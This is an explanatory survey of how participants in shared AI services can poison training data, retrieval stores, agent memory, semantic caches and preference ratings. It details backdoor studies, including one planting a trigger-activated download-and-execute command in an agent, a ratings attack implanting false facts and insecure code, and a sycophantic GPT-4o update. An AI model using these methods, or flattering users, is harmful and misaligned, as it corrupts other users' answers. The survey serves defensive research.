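# Security of Shared AI Systems Against Data Supplied by Their Participants

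## Shared AI systems and how one participant's data can affect another

A shared AI system is a service in which many people or organisations send requests to the same AI model. Consumer chatbots and most of the AI features that companies buy for their staff work this way. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. These models are expensive to run, so providers save a lot of money by having all their customers share one.

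Sharing an AI system raises more security questions because data travels from users to the system as well as from the model to users. A participant is any person or organisation that may use the system and put data into it. Users rate answers, upload documents and submit examples for further training, and AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps) keep notes that they read again later. As a result, one participant can sometimes change the answers that someone else receives. A write path is a route by which this can happen. Many participants are tenants, which are customers, usually organisations, whose data and settings the provider means to keep separate from everyone else's.

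### The parts of a shared service

The central part of a shared AI system is the base model. It consists of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output. Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and machine learning in multitenant solutions*, a guide for software companies, describes three arrangements. A provider can train a separate model for each tenant, run one model for all of them, or start from a common model and tune a version for each. A provider that runs one model for all tenants may also train it on data from all of them, in which case the guide tells the provider to get their agreement and remove identifying information. These conditions protect privacy but would not stop a tenant from supplying harmful data.

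A customer can pay for their own deployment and still share a model with other customers. Each deployment on the Azure OpenAI service has its own address, but Microsoft notes that other Azure customers use the same underlying models.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset. It produces either a new set of weights or, with less computation, an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights used with an unchanged base model. LoRA is the common kind of adapter. Tuned models are normally private, and OpenAI promises its business customers that only they can use their custom models. But adapters are small enough to share easily, and people publish them for others to load.

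A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents. For each question, the service fetches passages that look relevant and adds them to the model's input, so the system can use new material without retraining. A tenant may have its own store, or many tenants' documents may share a single index. Microsoft tells developers who use a shared index to apply a tenant filter to every query, so the separation depends on application code getting the filter right each time. Agent memory, the records an agent saves from past work and reads in later sessions, can also belong to one user or to a group.

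The serving machines, the computers that run the model, also hold saved conversations, job queues, and caches. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the semantic cache, which providers including Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft have adopted. The cache stores the answer to one user's question and gives it to the next user who asks something similar. A small embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers. If the similarity between two lists is above a threshold that the operator sets, the cache returns the stored answer without running the large model. Providers often share one cache among several tenants, because more users means more repeated questions.

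The provider's policy mostly determines whether a participant's data is used to train the shared model. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed the privacy policies in force in May 2025 at six large American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Business customers often get different terms. OpenAI, for example, does not train on their data unless they opt in.

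The consumer route can operate without an attacker, as an episode at OpenAI shows. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, whose training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward signal. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the shift to several changes acting together and said the ratings had probably amplified it. The ratings' exact contribution is unknown, but they gave ordinary users a write path because they entered the training of a model that OpenAI then served to everyone.

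### Poisoning, backdoors and success rates

Two reference documents define data poisoning differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2 E2025), limits it to training, where the adversary controls part of the data from which the model learns. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of risks from the non-profit software-security organisation OWASP, also includes tampering with embedding data, the numerical form in which retrieval systems index text. NIST covers planted documents too, but classifies them as prompt injection.

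A provider that never trains on customers' data prevents them from carrying out data poisoning in NIST's sense, but its retrieval store may still accept anything. The wider sense of data poisoning, which is supplying data chosen to change how a model or the system around it behaves, is therefore more useful for shared systems.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 experiment called BadNets. BadNets added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and then misclassified any image that contained it. A backdoor can leave behaviour unchanged until the trigger appears, so OWASP warns that ordinary testing may miss it.

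In a classic backdoor attack, the attacker must both poison the training data and put the trigger into the later input. On a shared service, the victim can supply the trigger unwittingly. For example, if the trigger is a company's name, anyone who asks about the company activates the backdoor. A backdoor that responds only to a secret string is mostly useful to someone who knows the string, for instance to bypass the model's safety rules.

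Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the system does what the attacker wanted. This rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as success. Zhang and colleagues report separately how often a planted cache entry matches the victim's question and how often the injected instruction succeeds. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a data-theft attack whose rate counts any attempt that recovers at least one new record, however little of the database the attacker has seen. It also helps to know how often the system gives the attacker's preferred answer without an attack. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this field are routinely incomparable because papers start from different assumptions and use different methods, and percentages from two papers can seldom be ranked together.

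### Changing answers and reading secrets

NIST classifies attacks by what they damage. An attack on availability stops others from using the system. An attack on integrity makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. A privacy compromise, called a breach of confidentiality in older computer security work, exposes information to someone with no right to it. For generative models, NIST adds misuse, where a user bypasses the owner's restrictions. The subject here is attacks on integrity in which one participant changes the answers that others receive.

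One participant in a shared AI system can read another's confidential data without changing the answers the victim receives. In experiments in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), one client of a model server restored another client's saved conversation in all 200 trials, although each client had its own valid key. In 126 of those trials, the model then reproduced the victim's secret.

The same shared component can leak one participant's data to another and let one participant corrupt the answers another receives. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier research on caches mostly concerned leaks, such as working out from response times what other users had asked. Their own attack instead plants an answer for another user to receive, and it achieved a hit rate of 86% in their tests of response hijacking. Shared notes carry both risks too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural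 Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent writes one member's unpublished crystallography methods into a common playbook, then reveals them when a colleague asks what the group is doing. If the first member had supplied a false method, the colleague would have received bad advice through the same playbook.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) draws roughly this distinction between attacks that pass from data into the model and attacks that extract data from it. It also notes that the two interact, since poisoning can make it easier to discover whether a given record was in the training set. Still, a control that stops tenants from reading each other's files does not necessarily stop them from influencing each other's answers.

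### Where prompt injection ends

Language models receive instructions and data together as one run of text. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by getting text into the input that the model treats as an instruction, overriding what the application's designer or the user wanted. Vassilev and colleagues call the attack direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the attacker hides the text in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

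An injection of this kind affects only a single run if the system saves nothing from it. Poisoning leaves behind data that can affect later runs. Unlike an injection, a poisoned document does not need to contain an instruction, because a plausible falsehood is enough.

Prompt injection and poisoning overlap. A hidden instruction in a permanent document store will steer one run after another, and an agent with a memory can make a passing injection last by writing it down. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) addresses what happens when an agent carries untrusted input forward instead of just processing it. Persistence therefore distinguishes the two better than wording does. An injection steers the run in which it arrives, and it becomes poison once the system has stored it where other runs will read it.

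### Four questions for every case

Attacks on shared systems differ so much that a success rate alone is a poor measure of the danger. They can be compared by what the attacker is allowed to write, whom they reach, how long the effect lasts, and what the attacker must know.

An attacker may be able to supply anything from a single click on a rating button to an adapter with millions of parameters. NIST's taxonomy distinguishes control over training data, control over resources the model reads while answering, control over the model's weights, and query access, which is the ability to send requests. Every user has query access, and it is all the attacker needs in *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), a paper on defending semantic caches. The attacker sends a request built to resemble a question other people will ask and to draw a malicious answer from the model, and the cache automatically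 stores that answer.

Which users are affected depends on which part of the service is poisoned. Poisoned shared weights can affect every user, or only those whose questions contain a trigger. A poisoned cache entry affects users who ask roughly the same question, and a poisoned document affects those whose searches retrieve it.

How long one participant's data can affect others also varies widely. A cache entry lasts only until the cache discards it, and an administrator can delete a document in seconds. Model weights are harder to clean because deleting a bad record from the training set doesn't change a model already trained on it. The provider has to retrain the model, apply an approximate correction, or restore an earlier version. OpenAI's full rollback in April 2025 took about 24 hours, even though it had a good earlier version to restore.

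A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little more than an ordinary user can see, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. *Similarity Is Not Validity* assumes the attacker knows the cache's matching rule and has complete access to the embedding model, but doesn't know the exact wording of the victim's future question. Zhang and colleagues assume a much less informed attacker, who cannot inspect the embedding model or learn the threshold and prepares the attack on a publicly available embedding model instead. White-box tests are the right way to evaluate a defence because they show the worst case, but black-box results are better evidence of how likely an attack is in practice.

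### A service with three tenants

Suppose a provider sells a research assistant to a hospital, an insurer and a hostile supplier of medical devices, which wants the other two to receive answers that favour its products. If the provider shares as much of the system among these customers as is convenient, the supplier has five paths by which data it writes can affect the hospital's answers.

| What the supplier writes | How it reaches the hospital | With fixed weights | With data isolation |
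|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and chats | The provider trains the common model on them | Closed | Open, unless isolation covers training data |
| An adapter | The hospital loads it | Open | Closed, unless tenants may load each other's adapters |
| A document | The hospital's searches retrieve it | Open | Closed, except in collections meant for everyone |
| A note in agent memory | The hospital's agent reads it | Open | Closed if each tenant has its own memory |
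| A question to the assistant | The cache reuses the answer | Open | Closed if each tenant has its own cache |

The list does not include data used to fine-tune the supplier's own model, as long as the hospital's requests never reach that model. The application has to block those requests because, according to Microsoft, Azure OpenAI does not enforce access control for each deployment.

Fixing a model's weights, so that no participant's data can change them while the model is in service, blocks only one of the five ways one participant's data can affect another. The other four change the extra weights used alongside the base model, the text it receives, or the stored answer that replaces its output. Fixing the weights also doesn't undo earlier training. If the supplier filled public websites with slanted product reviews and the developer trained on them, the model keeps whatever it learned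 from them. And if the provider stores this year's ratings to train next year's model, fixing the weights only delays the ratings' effect until the next release.

Data isolation, which prevents one tenant's data from being read by another or used in another's answers, works better here, but only under certain conditions. Separate document indexes do not help if all three tenants share a cache, and a promise to isolate documents does not cover training. Some sharing is also deliberate. The provider may run a common library of device manuals, and the supplier would be an appropriate contributor. The effect of a false manual there depends on how the library ranks documents. Isolation between tenants also does not protect the hospital from a dishonest employee, or from an outsider whose emailed attachment ends up in the hospital's own index.

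With both defences in place, the supplier can still affect the hospital through the common library, any exchange of adapters that the provider permits, and whatever the base model learned before release. If the provider also closed the library and the exchange, and never again trained on tenants' data, nothing the supplier then submitted could change what the hospital received. Security researchers call this property non-interference, but achieving it this way would also deprive the hospital of the manuals.

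## A few hundred poisoned documents in a common training corpus

A shared model with fixed weights keeps what it learned before release. Most of that learning happens in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text called a corpus. Developers gather much of this text from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page, or comment on one, may be able to add to the training data of a model that many people will use.

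Earlier experiments on pretraining poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, so they did not test whether the honest text would outweigh an attacker's contribution. On that assumption, large models look fairly safe, because an attacker would need 260 million tokens of poison to reach 0.1% of a corpus of 260 billion.

### The same 250 documents at every model size

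Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and let their share of the corpus fall as the models grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a given amount of computing, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. Each corpus had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. For the two smaller model sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

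The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each one opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a model useless whenever it reads a particular website. The researchers chose it mainly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be measured only once the model has learned to refuse them.

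They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token given the tokens before it))

A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of draws from 50 equally likely tokens. The models continued 300 excerpts of ordinary text with and without the trigger, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

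The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The poisoned text therefore made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model still learned the backdoor, despite training on almost 22 times as much text as the smallest.

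"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the results varied more with model size at 250 poisoned documents than at 500. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published a curve for each of the four model sizes, and the curves largely overlap at 500 documents. At 250, the smallest model learned the behaviour later than the others and ended with a rise of about 240, compared with 400 or more for the larger three. The backdoor generally began to work after a model had been trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, which is consistent with the failure of the runs that used only 100.

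Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a different behaviour, switching from English to German in response to a trigger. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point and varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share. The formula they fitted to these results has no term for the size of the dataset, though they warn that many other formulas would fit the same range. The attack was less efficient when each training step contained many poisoned examples, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. An attacker avoids this problem if the poisoned documents end up scattered across a corpus.

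Other researchers have confirmed that pretraining backdoors work, but not that the required number of poisoned documents is constant. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reproduced two earlier attacks in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but altered 235 million of its 210 billion training tokens, or about 0.1%, the share that the older experiments assumed.

### Why honest text does not dilute a trigger

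A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. If a model has learned that a rare phrase precedes gibberish, training it on another billion tokens without the phrase does little to weaken the association. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution. They found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples when they poisoned fine-tuning sets. Other researchers have planted backdoors through the ratings used in preference tuning. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding clean examples strengthened a backdoor in some fine-tuning experiments, apparently because the contrast helped the model link the behaviour to its trigger.

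Honest text does protect a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of a training corpus and measured how much worse the resulting models became at predicting clean text. If ε is the corrupted share and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, their results roughly follow

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. Under the simplest mathematical assumptions a would be 2, so a tenth of the share would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, but the damage still shrinks as the share does.

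A backdoor, by contrast, need not affect general quality. Souly and colleagues tested a poisoned Pythia model on seven standard benchmarks and found no significant difference from the original.

### A planted command that survives later training

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model to follow instructions, then apply preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to give answers like those people rated well. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours successful attempts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor could survive all three stages when the developer's own data was clean.

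The researchers trained three models of the Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer to run. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so one memorised command can serve many purposes.

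The more effective of the two triggers was any file path containing a chosen company's name. People at that company would mention such paths in ordinary requests, so the attacker would not have to place anything in the input. The wording of the poisoned documents also mattered. Some imitated chat transcripts in which an assistant issues the command, while others stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software fix. After all the later training, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model with the prose documents and 3.2% with the transcripts. Prose is also harder for defenders to filter out.

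The table gives results for the prose version with the company-name trigger, averaged over three training runs. In each cell, the first figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 samples contained the command, and the second is the share of all samples that contained it.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
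|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% / 0.3% | 14.2% / 0.7% | 15.4% / 0.8% | 13.1% / 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% / 0.1% | 55.9% / 14.1% | 56.0% / 13.6% | 51.9% / 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% / 3.8% | 92.0% / 48.7% | 91.3% / 48.3% | 92.7% / 50.9% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible, because it taught the model the conversation format used in the tests. The two later stages changed little. Success also rose steeply with model size, even though all three models were trained on the same amount of poisoned data. However, results varied a lot between runs. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's final score ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs.

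The chance that a single request goes wrong is 50.9%, which is still very high, rather than the headline 92.7%. Hu and colleagues prefer the larger figure because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The two measures differ by a larger factor for their other trigger, a string of rare characters that the attacker has to plant in something the agent reads. With that trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command in 1.8% of samples. If every prompt had carried the same 1.8% risk, at least one of 32 tries would have succeeded on 1 − (1 − 0.018)^32, or about 44%, of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts.

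The poisoned models very rarely produced the command without a trigger. After the later training, they never produced it on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they did so in at most 0.06% of samples on trigger-free versions of the rare-string tests. Models trained without poison never produced it. But these checks do not adequately test for false triggers in the company-name case. The test prompts for that trigger were requests to set up software, where running a downloaded script is a fairly natural response, and the trigger-free tests deliberately left out such requests. Hu and colleagues do not report what happens when the same setup requests name a different company, so some of the 92.7% may be a response to the kind of request and not to the name.

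The attack also needed far more than a few hundred documents. A share of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. With 250 documents, success was 0% at every size tested. With 2,500, the best result came from the rare string in the largest model, where the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, or 0.07% of samples. Those 2,500 documents together hold slightly more text than the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiments.

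It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents is what matters for this behaviour. With the rare-string trigger, 50,000 documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens gave 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, while 50,000 in a corpus of 100 billion tokens gave 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model. The difference looks like dilution, but each figure comes from a single run, and runs vary so much that it could be chance.

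Some planted behaviours survive later training less well. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often each model gave the favoured company's version of a sentence a higher probability than the rival's. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the largest model's preference moved 19 percentage points towards the favoured company during pretraining, but only 2.6 points of that shift remained after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size.

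The difference in behaviour may explain this. A general preference affects many ordinary answers, so there are many opportunities to correct it during ordinary fine-tuning, while the cue for a specific command may never appear. The case of the medical-device supplier that fills the web with slanted reviews is much closer to the experiment by Graf and colleagues. Their evidence suggests that the reviews would probably have little effect once the developer had fine-tuned the model.

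### Getting text into the corpus

Souly, Hu and their colleagues placed the poison directly in the training data, so their experiments show its effects but not how easily an outsider could get it there. Anthropic considers access to the corpus, rather than the number of documents needed, the attacker's main difficulty. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

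Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would reach a training corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tried would yield a poisoned document. The attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Just over 6,000 of those pages would have a comment section, and automated posting could handle that volume. Advertisements would not work, because their content does not appear in the text that such crawlers save.

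This estimate probably overstates the attacker's chances. The figure of 250 comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, while the simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words. Graf and colleagues also studied having a model rewrite web text before a developer trains on it, and found that rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs. They posted nothing on live websites and tested only one set of filters, so an attacker's odds against a commercial developer could be quite different.

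Some datasets are easier to poison because they are lists of web addresses whose contents each user downloads separately. An attacker who buys a lapsed address can change what later users receive. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

The largest model in any of these poisoning experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest one with the planted command had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attacks were still becoming more successful at the largest sizes they tested. Anthropic says it is unclear whether a constant number of poisoned documents would still be enough for larger models or more complex behaviours. The weak results with 2,500 documents are a good reason to take the doubt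 about complex behaviours seriously.

### Removing a backdoor or finding it

Further training on clean text weakens a backdoor, but slowly. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the German-switching behaviour faded at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Clean training can also help the attacker by making a backdoor harder to find by accident, as happened when one poisoned model soon stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger.

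Targeted training worked much better. Fine-tuning a poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of questions asked in German and answered in English reduced the attack's success almost to zero. These examples did not contain the trigger, but they directly targeted the planted behaviour. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot count on having the right examples, and in the agent experiments, clean training that included safety data did not remove the command.

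A developer can also search a finished model for triggers. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested search methods on about 800 models with backdoors planted through fine-tuning. The methods were given the model's weights and a description of the unwanted behaviour. Three methods that optimise a prompt step by step never recovered a trigger. Trying candidates one at a time recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the real trigger in the list of about 24,000 candidates. A defender could not be sure that their list contained the trigger, especially if it were a phrase or a whole family of file paths.

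Another scanner lets the model write freely and relies on it to reproduce some of the poison it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was obsessive writing about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. Customers who rent access to a hosted model also cannot run searches that need the weights, so they have to rely on the provider.

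Hu and colleagues suggest checking an agent's commands before they run, because the attack must eventually issue a command, whatever triggered it. They did not test this. The check would suit an agent that downloads scripts, but it would not protect someone who asks a poisoned model which supplier to choose and acts on the answer.

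## User ratings that retrain a shared model

When user ratings feed into training, every user can influence the model, but with less control over the training data than someone who plants a web page for a crawler to collect. The person who plants the page writes all of the poisoned text, whereas a user who rates answers chooses only the question and the rating, and the model writes the answer.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could use ratings to teach a model a false fact that other users would then receive. The team, from MIT and IBM, first posted the paper in July 2025 and later revised it to add experiments. Providers have had reasons to think retraining on user ratings is fairly safe. One person's votes should have little effect among millions, and researchers have often described preference tuning as changing a model's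 tone or style but not its factual knowledge.

### How a rating changes the weights

The main experiments used a form of preference tuning called KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for data like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Many other methods need someone to compare two answers to the same question, whereas KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss:

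L(θ) = average over all (x, y, f) in D of [1 − σ(f × β × (r − z₀))]

r = log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

z₀ = KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the set of ratings. Each entry holds a prompt x, the model's answer y and a rating f, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- θ stands for the model's weights, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with those weights gives the answer y to the prompt x.
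- π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The number r therefore measures how much more likely the answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed and negative if the answer has become less likely.
- z₀ is the average of r over the answers the model would now give to x. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.
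- β controls how quickly further changes stop mattering. Hillel and colleagues set it to 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so r and z₀ are both zero and every example has a loss of 0.5. Suppose training then makes one answer ten times as likely while z₀ stays close to zero. Then r becomes log 10, or about 2.3. The loss falls to about 0.44 if the user gave the answer a thumbs-up and rises to about 0.56 if the user gave it a thumbs-down. Because training reduces the loss, it makes answers with a thumbs-up more common and answers with a thumbs-down rarer.

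The z₀ term discourages broad changes to the model's behaviour. If the model raises r for a well-rated answer through such a change, z₀ rises too and the loss hardly improves. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a way to make the model learn exactly what made an answer good. It probably also suits an attacker, who wants to change one belief without making the model visibly worse at everything else.

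Some ratings can also count more than others. The original version of KTO has separate weights for good and bad examples, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend raising the weight of whichever kind is scarce. With one good example for every ten bad ones, they would give each good example 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. This is sensible when the ratings are honest, but it gives an attacker's thumbs-up the same extra weight.

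### Why the attacker wants an undecided model

An attacker can't reward an answer that the model never gives, and gains little by rewarding one that it always gives, since training can hardly make that answer more likely. Hillel and colleagues therefore look for prompts to which the model sometimes gives a true answer and sometimes a false one, for instance prompts that ask it to choose between the two at random. The attacker gives the false answer a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down.

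A simplified calculation shows why an even split works well. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability p. The attacker gets to reward it in a share p of attempts. Each time, the pull on the model's preference between the two answers is proportional to 1 − p, the room left for improvement. The average pull per attempt is therefore proportional to

p × (1 − p)

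This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so one attempt at p = 0.5 has about the same effect as 25 attempts at p = 0.99. Thumbs-down ratings on the true answer give the same expression. A real model spreads its probability over a vast number of possible answers, and every rating changes weights that also affect other prompts, so these figures illustrate the principle but don't predict how many ratings an attack needs.

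The expression is also per attempt, not per submitted rating. An attacker with unlimited free requests could ask repeatedly until a rare false answer appeared and rate only that one. At p = 0.01 this takes about 100 tries, but the resulting rating shifts the model almost twice as much as one given at p = 0.5. Limiting only the number of ratings would not prevent this.

Training begins with two identical models, so r starts at zero for every prompt. Hillel and colleagues' further explanation, that their attack selects prompts where r starts near zero, therefore can't account for why some prompts work better than others.

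So far the training has only changed how the model answers the attacker's unusual prompt, but other users will ask a plain question. The attacker can help the change carry over by including that plain question in the prompt, so that the model learns to associate the false answer with it. Only an experiment can show whether the change does carry over.

### What the poisoned ratings changed

Hillel and colleagues worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked results on another model of similar size. They used simulated logs rather than attacking a live service. In these logs, false answers had positive ratings and true ones had negative ratings. They mixed the logs with UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that stood in for other users' feedback. In a separate test, they confirmed that GPT-5, a much stronger model, divided its answers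 fairly evenly when asked to choose at random.

In one experiment, the false fact concerned an invented animal, and 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned. The researchers asked the model to choose between a false statement about the animal and the kind of answer an unpoisoned model would give. The model chose the false statement 5% of the time before training, 51% after the weaker form of the attack, and 65% after the stronger form. When the researchers put the poisoned examples directly into the training data instead of getting the model to produce them, it chose the false statement 97% of the time.

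These are large changes from 5%, but a model that picked between two statements at random would score about 50%. The weaker attack therefore removed the model's resistance to the falsehood but gave it little preference for the falsehood over the other statement. Even after the stronger attack, the model chose the other statement about a third of the time.

The model chose false stories more often when they were financial news, even though a smaller share of the data was poisoned. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, it chose the false story 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. One false story reported an emergency interest-rate rise by the US Federal Reserve. This result is less certain than the others because it conflicts with the paper's first version.

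Multiple-choice tests also favour the attack because they closely resemble the attacker's prompts, which present the model with two statements and ask it to pick one. Most people ask chatbots open questions. When Hillel and colleagues tested the model with open questions, ordinary volumes of poisoned examples did not implant the false facts, and even 5,000 examples produced them in only 16% of answers. With direct access to the training data, the rate was 93%. Preference tuning can evidently teach a model new facts, but an outsider limited to prompts and ratings is much less able to make it do so.

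Insecure code was the exception. The researchers rewarded programs that connect to a website without checking its certificate, the document that proves the site is genuine. Afterwards, 60% of the model's open-ended answers contained the flaw. One possible reason is that the model can already write the program and only has to turn off one check, whereas an invented animal is entirely new to it. A single flaw is weak evidence for a general rule about code. Still, a programmer who copies such an answer may not notice the flaw, because the program runs normally.

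The poisoning barely affected the model's general ability. When the attacker had direct access to the data, the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. A provider that relied on such tests would see no reason to hold back the poisoned version.

The researchers also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and found an effect of about 11%. They call this comparable to KTO's result and conclude that the weakness doesn't depend on the training method. But so small an effect is better evidence that the attack still works under DPO than that it works equally well.

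### Whether honest ratings drown out the attack

An attacker could not plausibly supply 10% of all ratings on a large service. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the "Love" reactions that users can attach to its messages. The training set had a million examples, 100,000 of which had received a Love. An attacker would need 100,000 poisoned examples to make up 10% of that set. The 100 examples in the financial-news test would make up 0.01% of it.

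Souly and colleagues found that, for backdoors planted in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If the same is true of user ratings, the size of the service offers little protection. Hillel and colleagues cite this finding to support their concern. The comparison is only partly apt, because a backdoor's trigger is rare, while many honest users will ask about the Federal Reserve and interest rates and rate the answers.

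KTO gives honest ratings some influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about two answers to the same prompt, and the method weights good and bad ratings equally, training raises the relative probability of the majority's choice. Under DPO, the model can in the worst case still favour the minority's answer. They also prove that an example has almost no effect once training has moved the model very far towards or away from it, so a mistaken thumbs-up that contradicts everything else the model has learned tends to have little effect. But every example starts at the steepest point of the logistic curve, where its influence is greatest, so a false rating loses influence only if other data push the model strongly against it.

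Attacks are therefore more likely to succeed on obscure subjects. The hostile medical device supplier in the earlier example would have trouble training a model to say that a famous drug is dangerous, because other people ask about the drug and rate the answers. A claim about a little-known pump might receive no opposing ratings. Nobody has tested this directly, and UltraFeedback was not a realistic sample of what a chatbot's other users would say about the poisoned subjects.

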